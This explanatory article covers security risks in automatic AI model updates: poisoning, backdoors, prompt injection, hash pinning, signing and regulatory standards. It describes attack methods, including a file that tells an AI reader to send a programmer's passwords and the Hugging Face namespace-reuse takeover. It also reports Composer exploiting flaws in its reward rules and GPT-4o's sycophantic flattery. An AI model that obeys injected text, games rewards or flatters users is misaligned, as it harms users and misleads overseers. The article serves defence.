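# Security risks of automatic AI model updates, and whether every update should be scanned

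## What an AI update changes, and how it can be attacked

An AI update is any change to the behaviour of an AI system that people already use. The obvious case is when a company trains a better model and moves its customers to it. A chatbot or coding assistant can also behave differently after a change to its standing instructions, a new document in its search index or a new release of a software library. Many of these changes now happen automatically, on a schedule or as a by-product of ordinary use, and nobody reads them first. This is a security problem because an attacker who can influence an update can reach everyone who receives it.

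### The parts that can change

The table below lists the main parts of a deployed system. Its last column is a generalisation, since practice differs a good deal between companies.

| Part | What it is | Who usually changes it | Does the user hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output | The company that trains the model | Usually for a named release, often not for smaller revisions |
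| Adapter | A small add-on set of weights that specialises a model for one task or customer | The model's provider, or a developer building on the model | Rarely |
| System prompt and chat template | Standing instructions that precede every conversation, and the formatting rules that join them to the user's message | The application's developer; the template often comes with the model files | Rarely |
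| Retrieval index and memory | Documents that the system searches before answering, and notes that it keeps from earlier sessions | Whoever adds documents; the system itself, as people use it | Seldom for the index, sometimes for memory |
| Tools | Outside services that the model can call, such as a web browser or a company database | The tool's operator, often a third party | Seldom, unless the tool needs a new permission |
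| Packages | Software libraries on which everything else runs | Outside maintainers, through a public registry | Almost never |

It makes sense to count a document in a search index as an update. A company can teach a model about its products by training it further on product manuals (fine-tuning), or it can leave the model unchanged and have the system look up the manuals when it answers. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends the same protections for both methods because both use the manuals to control the model's behaviour.

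No single party sees all of these changes. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted AI service into layers and identifies who controls each. When customers use a model over the internet, the provider controls the weights, the adapters and the software that serves them. The developer who builds an application on the model controls the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the memory and the tools. Web pages and files from strangers also enter the system while it runs. The developer can do little to check what the provider serves on a given day, and even less when buying through a reseller. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences, and the cryptographic and hardware ones that guard against the provider all require the provider's cooperation.

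Some supplier changes are obvious. The market research firm IDC (2026) reported in September that on November 12 OpenAI would end direct access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Unannounced changes are harder to manage, and OWASP lists "silent model updates" among the things a customer's supply-chain controls need to handle.

### One automatic pipeline, step by step

An update pipeline is the chain of automated steps that collects data, builds a new version, checks it and puts it into use. In March 2026, Cursor published *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which describes the pipeline it uses to retrain Composer, its own coding model, on users' behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of training in which a model acts, receives a number as a reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards.

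The cycle begins in the editor, where software on the user's side records how people respond to Composer's work. Each round gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on the prompts, code and editor actions of people who turn off the Privacy Mode setting, and does not train on the data of people who turn it on.

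Cursor then converts those responses into rewards. The exact formula for Composer is not public, but an earlier system shows the idea. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trained Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model could get a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion gives an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold them below it. Cursor's actual rule for Tab was more complicated and took into account the size of a suggestion, among other things,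 but under either rule users' actions determine what the model learns.

The pipeline uses the rewards to calculate an adjustment to all of Composer's weights. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Cursor runs the checkpoint through its evaluation suites to see whether it has become noticeably worse at anything. One of these suites is CursorBench. In a talk reproduced in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described it as a set of private engineering tasks, mostly from Cursor's own code, which the company keeps out of training so that the model cannot have seen the answers.

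If the results are good, the checkpoint goes live behind "Auto", the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user. Users' responses to it then feed the next round. Each cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues want it that short partly because the training works best on data from the same version they are adjusting. They don't mention notifying users when one checkpoint replaces another.

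At full speed this comes to nearly five versions a day. A billion tokens is very roughly 750 million words of English, which would take one person about 50,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. So people can't review the training data by reading it all, and they couldn't interpret the changed weights by reading them either. Cursor's staff do monitor the model's behaviour over time, and have found Composer exploiting flaws in its reward rules.

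Such fast updates were rare when Cursor wrote about Tab, which took one and a half to two hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues noted then that most other providers released a named model every few months. Cursor has not said whether Composer still runs on the five-hour cycle, though Cursor's *Grok 4.6* confirms that the company was still offering Composer in August 2026. Learning from users, however, is common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may use whole chat and coding conversations for training when users allow it. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied that content into the conversation.

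What users teach one model can also reach other models. Cursor and its partner SpaceXAI trained a larger model, Grok 4.5, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including people's interactions with coding agents. Cursor in turn built Composer 2.5, the May 2026 version, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model therefore carried whatever Moonshot's training had put there before Cursor began its own training.

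### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It does not always require breaking into a system. In an example from OWASP, a shop's recommendation system learns from customer reviews. An attacker opens fake accounts and posts praise for certain products, and the system starts to recommend them more often.

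A system poisoned in that way misbehaves all the time, so the owner has a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor, by contrast, is planted behaviour that appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. For example, an attacker might get a bank's fraud detector to learn to approve any transfer of one particular sum, while otherwise working normally. Ordinary testing will probably miss this backdoor, because testers have no reason to pick the sum that triggers it. In conventional software, a reviewer might find the exception by reading the code, but a model's weights can't be read that way.

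Prompt injection happens while a system is running, when a model follows instructions in untrusted text that it was only meant to process as content. For example, a programmer might ask an assistant to summarise a project in which one file tells any AI that reads it to send the programmer's passwords to an outside address. The injection succeeds if the assistant sends them. This is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the file all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces the boundaries between them.

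OWASP's definition of prompt injection is wider and includes text that users type themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners again ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications in August 2026.

In principle, a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone retrains or replaces it, whereas a prompt injection lasts only while the hostile text is in the model's context. But automatic updates can make an injection's effects last long after that text is gone, if the assistant saves the hostile instruction to its memory or the session later becomes training data.

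### Where attackers can enter

In a pipeline like Cursor's there are three places to attack, and they call for rather different skills.

One point of attack is the data the system learns from. Composer learns from recorded sessions produced by members of the public. An attacker could open accounts, leave Privacy Mode off and consistently reward a bad habit, such as using an unsafe library. An attacker could also publish code and wait for real users to open it in their editors. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a few such sessions among billions of tokens would have any effect. Systems that never retrain are vulnerable in a similar way if they search documents that outsiders can edit.

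An update can also create a risk by changing the model's behaviour, even if nobody tampers with anything. Training that makes a model follow instructions more readily may also make it more likely to follow a stranger's instructions, and an attacker only has to discover this before the owner does. Engineers call it a regression when a new version loses a property that the old one had. Cursor tests for regressions, but CursorBench, the only suite that Jackson and colleagues name, measures engineering work, so a model could become easier to hijack without its score falling. A developer who rents a model is in an even weaker position, because the provider may replace the model after the developer has thoroughly tested an application against it.

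The remaining entry point is the pipeline that builds and ships the update, which includes the training code, the storage that holds the weights, the servers, and any outside packages and models. OWASP warns that software running during development often has access to the training data and the weights, so a single malicious library can alter either. An attacker may also corrupt a model before the pipeline's owner obtains it. The owner's own security can't prevent this, because the tampering happens on someone else's computers.

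An attack can combine these routes. For example, a hijacked package may insert poisoned examples into the training data, leaving the owner to deal with both a break-in and a poisoning.

### Checks on an update, and four views of what to do

A scan is an automated inspection of data, files, weights or behaviour for signs of attack. A gate stops an update from going live unless it passes set checks. Monitoring means watching a system after release for unintended behaviour. Rollback means returning to the previous version after a bad update.

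A company can easily confuse scanning with gating, and may then think itself safer than it is. A scan only produces a report, and the update ships regardless unless something acts on the result. OWASP likewise warns that inventories of a system's models, data and software block nothing until an organisation builds a step that reads them. Cursor's evaluation stage is a gate because a checkpoint with poor results is not released, though any gate can stop only the problems its tests measure.

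People who work on this problem lean towards one of four views, though few hold only one. Some would scan every update. They think a machine should examine any change that a person can't, and that no update should go live without passing. Others put more trust in controlling where updates come from. They would restrict who can contribute data or code, and require a record of each component's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has altered it. They would also require digital signatures to show that nobody swapped a file along the way.

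Others expect some bad updates to get through whatever anyone does, so they try to limit the damage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP similarly advises, for prompt injection, designing the surrounding system as if the model's defences will eventually fail, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go. Still others favour updating quickly. They argue that old versions also have weaknesses, often ones that attackers already know about, and that checking a fix delays the protection it provides.

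A company can do some of all four, but users stay on the old version while it inspects an update, and engineers who are building scanners have less time to cut back permissions. The disagreement is over where the effort should go when updates arrive faster than people can review them.

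## The case for scanning every update

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose a company feeds its assistant 1,000 documents containing hostile instructions, and the assistant obeys 12 of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, is 1.2% for that version. After the next round of training, the rate may be lower, about the same or much higher, and the company can't tell which from the old figure. People who want to scan every update conclude that an updated model is a new system, and that its owner should treat it as untested until new tests are complete.

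With ordinary software, engineers can partly get around this problem. When a programmer changes one function, colleagues can read the change, trace which other parts of the program use that function and concentrate their tests there. They can't do this after retraining a model, because nobody can read the changed weights. To find out whether training on more Python code has made the assistant easier to fool with a hostile email, an engineer has to test it with such emails.

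Old results are a poor guide to whether an update has added a backdoor, even when the update is small, because an attacker designs a backdoor to leave everything else unchanged. They are often still a decent guide to accidental faults, since small changes usually have small effects.

The claim is that every update should be checked before it goes live, and that an owner should not exempt one because it looks small. The checks can differ between updates, since a new software library calls for different ones from a new set of weights. Official guidance supports checking updates before they go live more clearly than it supports ruling out exemptions for small ones.

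### What the standards recommend

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes close to the new-system argument. Under provision 11.2, a developer "should treat major AI system updates as though" each were a new version of the model, and so "undertake a new security testing and evaluation process". The Code is voluntary, and even for organisations that adopt it, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The provision doesn't mention minor updates, and the Code doesn't define "major".

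Some of the firmer provisions apply to changes of any size. Organisations "shall" check and clean their data, and again whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. That would cover every cycle of a pipeline like Cursor's. They "shall" also review the security risks of any new or altered setting. Another provision requires security testing of all released models. A strict reading could apply this to every checkpoint, but under a more lenient one, an organisation could check the data for a small retraining run without ever running test attacks on the resulting model.

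The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of "major" updates, including a chatbot that moves to a new major version of its underlying language model and a fraud detector that undergoes major retraining with new datasets. For updates like these, it recommends penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and red teaming (simulated attacks). The guide also encourages automatic security updates, with automated regression tests, staged rollouts and a way to undo an update, so its recommendations evidently allow for both automation and scanning.

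The UK government considered stricter rules but kept the Code voluntary. Its 2024 consultation on a draft received 123 responses. *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of those who answered the relevant question supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, while some opponents wanted mandatory requirements immediately. The government also declined to add more detailed provisions, partly because it did not want to be prescriptive.

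The standard followed in December 2025, when the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the sentence on major updates word for word. The sentence is still a recommendation ("should"), and "major update" is still undefined. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw anything that conflicted with it, but AI companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. A large customer could write it into a contract, and ETSI has a companion document for assessing whether a system conforms.

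OWASP goes furthest towards covering every update. Its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a catalogue of security requirements meant to be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". The core goal of its chapter on model changes, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, is that "only authorized, validated models reach production". This goal makes no exception for small modifications, but OWASP is a non-profit with no power to enforce its standards.

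LRQA, which sells assurance services and so has a commercial interest in more frequent checks, welcomed the standard and warned that annual or infrequent validation is under pressure as AI systems change continuously. The arithmetic supports the warning. At one version every five hours, an annual audit would examine about one version in 1,750.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on poisoning cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. *Article 15*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It also requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components.

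Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might rank candidates and learn from which ones recruiters choose. If recruiters mostly pick from the top of the list, the tool will be trained on its own rankings as though they were independent evidence. The rule concerns bias, but an attacker could exploit the same loop, since a small amount of poisoned data that changes the rankings would also change the data for the next round of training.

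None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley says took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act names, including hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated this October, attributes the delay partly to missing "harmonised" standards. The law presumes that a company following one of these standards meets the corresponding requirements. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so a company that follows ETSI's security standard does not get that presumption.

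The Act also has its own version of the new-system argument. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that the provider must also have assessed those changes at the time of the original assessment.

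A provider could therefore describe its retraining loop once and release many later versions without a new assessment, although Article 15 would still apply to each version. Poisoned training would presumably fall outside the exception because the provider never planned for it, but the provider would have to detect the poisoning to know that the exception didn't apply.

Changes outside the exception are also hard to classify. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a working group of companies preparing for the Act complains that the law's definition of "substantial modification" is vague.

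General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules. When one company modifies another's model, the Commission's guidelines count the result as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the guidelines nor the Act settles who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. Computing power is a poor guide to security, because a short fine-tuning run on malicious examples could compromise a model while falling far below the threshold.

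A code of practice also covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it calls for a full risk-management process before a new release or a "significant update". The word "significant", like "major" and "substantial", leaves someone to decide which updates are too small to matter.

### A full gate, step by step

A thorough gate for new weights would have six steps, some of which also suit other kinds of update. In the first, software inspects the incoming data before training. It can look for duplicates, hidden text, known attack phrases or a burst of feedback from accounts all opened on the same day. OWASP also recommends monitoring for statistical anomalies, such as a sudden rise in coding sessions that use one obscure library.

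These checks should catch crude or large-scale poisoning, but they are likely to miss a few poisoned sessions that look like normal work. The UK government says in its Code that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The Code therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording the address and date of each page. The owner also needs a sample of normal data for comparison, and a way to remove one contributor's data later.

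When the owner approves a set of weights, software can compute a fingerprint, a short code that will almost certainly change if anything in the file changes. OWASP recommends comparing fingerprints before deployment and whenever an update arrives. A mismatch is a sign that the file is not the one the owner approved. This check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the owner approved them. Scanners can also search model files for hidden programs, since some file formats allow code to run as soon as a computer loads the model.

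Chat templates and system prompts are easier to inspect, because a person can read them. If the owner keeps the approved text, software can highlight every difference in the new version. This works well for spotting an obvious addition, such as an instruction to send data to a strange address, but less well for a harmless-looking sentence whose effect depends on the model. OWASP recommends having different people write, review and deploy such changes, so that one dishonest or careless employee can't do all three.

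The third step is to give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare the results. This can reveal unintended regressions, such as a coding assistant starting to skip security checks. It won't reveal faults that both versions share, or faults that the tasks don't trigger, which include most backdoors.

The comparison needs a frozen baseline, an old version that stays the same from one update to the next. If a gate accepts any version that scores no more than half a percentage point below its predecessor, twenty versions in a row could each lose half a point and pass. At nearly five versions a day, the system would be ten points worse in just over four days. A gate that applied the same limit against a frozen baseline would reject the second version, because it would score a full point below the baseline.

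The owner also needs to set the gate's thresholds beforehand. If 20 tests each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the company builds five versions a day, it can expect 20 × 5 × 0.01 = 1 false alarm daily. Looser thresholds would reduce the interruptions but let more real regressions through. Either way, running the gate requires someone to investigate the alarms.

After comparing ordinary behaviour, the owner runs an attack suite against the new version. This is a collection of hostile inputs, including prompt injections and attempts to persuade the model to break its rules. It can show that a new version is easier to hijack than the old one, even if it is better at its job. The UK government's guide recommends automated tests of this sort when a chatbot moves to a new major model, to check that its guardrails still work.

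A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3/300, or 1%, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, an assistant that reads 10,000 hostile pages would obey about 100 of them. The estimate also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the suite, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording until an attack works.

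The people who train the model should not see the test cases. If they do, the model may learn to refuse those sentences but still obey a paraphrase, which would raise its score without making it more secure. Cursor keeps its private engineering tasks out of training for a similar reason. The suite also needs new tests regularly as attackers invent new methods. The UK government recommends in its Code that companies use independent security testers.

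An update that passes these tests goes to a small share of users first. If a service handles a million conversations a day and gives the new version 1% of them, that version handles 10,000. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations should appear about ten times on the first day, but one that occurs once in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that day. A staged rollout is good at finding common problems that testers missed, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can wait until everyone has the update before using the trigger. The owner also needs monitoring that can detect a fault and a rule for when to stop the rollout.

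The last step is rollback, which requires a "known good state", a saved version of the whole system that the owner trusts. The UK government's guide recommends backing up models, clean data, prompts and other settings, and warns that a known good state is hard to maintain when a model learns continuously. If the system was poisoned months ago, the saved versions may be poisoned too, and the owner may have to train a new model. Rollback also can't make a password secret again once the bad version has leaked it.

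A company that rents its model can't perform all of these steps alone, and it can compare versions only while the provider keeps both available. The UK government's Code recommends that developers offer previews and versioned access so that customers can test a change before they have to accept it, and ETSI recommends the same.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

One objection to scanning every update is that a scan can catch only the problems it tests for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The fault came from OpenAI's own training choices, not from an outsider poisoning the data or breaking into the pipeline.

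OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fairly complete set of checks before release. The company ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests that could block a release. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the new model. The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

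The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the changes separately was not enough, which supports one part of the case for scanning.

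The automated evaluations of the finished model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good evaluation and A/B test results, and it gave the results more weight.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

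Supporters of scanning can answer that OpenAI already knew it didn't want a sycophantic model, but had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding such a test. On this view, the episode is an argument for better pre-release checks, and each failure leads to a new test that protects every later version.

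I find this reply convincing as far as accidents go, though it leaves something out. 

Before the release, some testers noticed that the model's behaviour was off, but they had no power to stop the launch when the metrics looked good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such judgements, even when an A/B test looks good. A company that copied only the new sycophancy test could still release an update with a different fault, one that testers had noticed but no test yet measured.

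The episode also weakens the case for exempting small updates. OpenAI had expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. If the company that built the update misjudged its importance, owners who scan only "major" updates can easily make the same mistake.

Adding a test after each failure helps only once somebody has discovered the failure, which is harder when the failure is a deliberate attack. Sycophancy appeared in everyday conversations, so OpenAI could recognise it within days and write a test for it. A backdoor may give users nothing to report until its trigger appears in an input.

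## The case for controlling where updates come from

Because backdoors are hard to find in a finished model, some people try to control where the model comes from. Google (2025) described models as an "uninspectable collection of weights" when it explained why developers should sign them. On this view, a company that can't tell whether a model is safe by inspecting it should ask who supplied the data, code and weights, and refuse anything it can't trace. Similarly, pharmacists don't test every tablet, but they buy sealed packs from known suppliers and use the batch numbers to recall a bad batch.

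*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out this argument in detail. A model's producer signs claims about it, for example that a file is the one they released, that they trained the model on certain data, or that it reached a certain test score. The user decides whose claims to believe, and stops trusting any signer whose claim turns out to be false.

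Controlling the source also reduces the number of possible attackers. A company that accepts weights from anyone could install a malicious file from a stranger, whereas one that accepts them from only two suppliers is exposed mainly to a break-in at a supplier or at the company itself. Unlike an attack suite, a check that a file came from the right supplier doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will do. It works the same way whatever someone has hidden in a substitute file.

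### Pinning to a hash

The fingerprints that OWASP recommends comparing before deployment are cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different results. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the hash of the first.

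Pinning means fixing a system to one exact version, so that it changes only when its owner decides. OpenAI can change which model the name "gpt-4o" refers to, so a pinned system would use a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 open-source systems that use language models and found that 72 (36%) used a name that can be reassigned in this way somewhere in their code. Even with a dated version of a hosted model, customers have to trust the provider not to change it, because they never receive the weights and so can't compute a hash to check.

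People who download models can check for themselves, and they have reason to. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) tracked 52,227 models on the most popular public hub. Owners had changed the files of about a third of these models after uploading them, on average about 12 times per model.

Suppose a travel company uses a translation model that a small group publishes on Hugging Face as "lingua-lab/translator". The company's server downloads and loads the latest version under that name at 2 a.m. every night. On Tuesday afternoon, somebody uploads a new file. It might be an improvement from the group, or it might come from a thief who has the group's password. Either way, the server loads it at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, and customers get its translations that morning. Comparing the download with the hash on the model's page wouldn't help,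 because the page now shows the new file's hash.

Now suppose the company's engineers tested Monday's version, recorded its hash and set the server to accept only a file that matches it. On Wednesday, the server computes the new file's hash, finds it doesn't match, keeps running Monday's version and alerts an engineer. The engineer can ask the group why the file changed, test it and update the pin if everything looks fine. In infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template*, the security architect Gigia Tsiklauri says scheduled refreshes like this one are typical. He recommends that a missing or changed version should stop the pipeline until a person investigates.

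The pin needs to cover more than the weights, because an attacker could change only the chat template or other settings distributed with the model. Hugging Face lets developers pin to a commit, which identifies the state of every file in a model's repository at one moment.

Pinning can also keep the travel company on an unsafe version. If the new file fixed a security weakness, the company keeps the weakness until somebody updates the pin. If Monday's version already had a backdoor, pinning keeps the backdoor in place.

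### When a name changes hands

The owner of a name can also change. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) describe two ways this happened on Hugging Face. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

In the simpler case, a publisher deletes its account and the name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it, upload a model under the old title and wait for programs that still request it. Users might notice that the model had stopped working in the meantime. In the other case, one organisation transfers a model to another, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the model keeps working. If the first organisation then deletes its account and an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users start to receive the attacker's model, with no interruption to warn them.

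Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two large cloud services. They found models that Google's Vertex AI still listed as verified although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their computers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to names an attacker could claim.

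Saraf and Balassiano removed their test models and reported the problem. Google now scans every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. Controlling sources can therefore require scanning too, though this scan checks ownership, not weights. The researchers recommend that developers pin models to a commit. An attacker's new repository would not contain the pinned commit, so the download would fail. For important systems, they also recommend scanning the model and then keeping a private copy.

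Pinning doesn't protect a user who chose the wrong model. Hemingway (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Integrity*, describes a malicious Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release and recorded 244,000 downloads before its removal. A careful engineer could have pinned that model and run the same malicious version every day. To avoid this, the engineer would need evidence of who published the model.

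### Signatures and attestations

A digital signature provides that evidence. The publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool that does this for models of any size or format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* on behalf of a group from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

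In the signing procedure CoSAI describes, the publisher's software computes a hash for each file in the release, which may include the weights, settings and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). It lists the hashes in a manifest, puts the manifest into a standard form and signs it. The user's software then checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. The check passes only if every file matches. In the format OpenSSF (2025) published, the signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model.

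The user also has to check whose signature it is, since an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key. OpenSSF's format works with ordinary keys and with "keyless" signing, in which the publisher proves their identity by logging in to an existing account. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the user to specify the identity they expect. This would give the travel company more flexibility than a pinned hash, because its server could accept any new version that Lingua Lab had signed. A file uploaded by a thief who had the group's Hugging Face password but not its signing key would fail the check.

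*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only certain files, such as the weights, and that those on open hubs rarely sign a whole release. If the chat template is unsigned, an attacker can change it without breaking the signature.

An attestation is a signed statement that ties a release to its source and to the process that built it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists what a record in the widely used SLSA format contains, including the system that did the build, its settings and the other software it used. Suppose a company builds every release on one server from code that two people have approved, and a thief steals the password for the package registry and uploads a release from a laptop. The thief's release has no attestation from the company's build server, so users who require one will reject it. The developers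 of Cline, a coding assistant, moved to attestations after an attack on its releases.

Training a model involves more steps than building ordinary software, and some take place on rented computers. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel that collects verifiable records at each stage from training to deployment and uses special hardware to make them harder to falsify.

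### Records of data and components

Dataset versioning applies the same idea to training data. The owner saves a fixed snapshot of the data before each training run, computes its hash and links the hash to the resulting checkpoint. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends recording the hash before training begins, in a log that allows additions but no changes. This prevents an attacker, or an employee hiding a mistake, from altering the record later.

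This would be especially useful in a pipeline like Cursor's. Suppose engineers discover on Friday that a group of fake accounts has been sending poisoned feedback since Tuesday. With good records, they can find the first checkpoint trained on it. Each checkpoint builds on the previous one, so they should also distrust every later version, which could be about 15 at five hours a cycle. But they would know which earlier version to return to. Without the records, they might have to guess or start again from a much older model.

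An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a system. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes it as a standardised record of a model's datasets, weights and methods. If someone discovers that a public dataset has been poisoned, a company with complete inventories can search them for every model that used it.

For most public models, that information is missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used OWASP's generator to build inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The inventories averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. The generator found basic details such as names and versions for every model, but training or reference datasets for only 38,542, or 39%. A company that refused every model without a named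 dataset would lose the other 61%. Even when a dataset is named, the name doesn't identify which version the publisher used.

### Changes made inside a company

Companies also need to control changes by their own staff. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but the person who made this one bypassed it. The company didn't identify the person or explain how they avoided the review.

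xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had already blamed an earlier problem on an unauthorised change. In February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the chatbot had briefly censored some sources.

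This case supports the argument for controlling sources. The change required no poisoned data or retraining, and a mandatory second approval could have stopped it before it reached users. A behavioural test might have missed an instruction about one political topic, at least until Grok began to mention that topic everywhere.

The promised checks had limits. On July 7, an update to other code in the system brought back old instructions that affected how Grok read users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours. A company that reviews edits to its main prompt can still miss instructions added by other code.

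Publishing the prompts made later changes easier to examine. When xAI adjusted Grok's prompt again that month, the programmer Simon Willison could link to the exact edit (Willison, 2025). Readers still had to trust that Grok was using the published prompt. An attestation is meant to confirm this kind of match.

### What a known source can't guarantee

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came from OpenAI itself, so a perfect record of its origin would have made no difference. Attackers have also shipped malicious releases with valid signatures. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* demonstrated that stolen staff credentials can be enough to replace a model in a company's own registry. If the company signs the model after the swap, it will sign the replacement.

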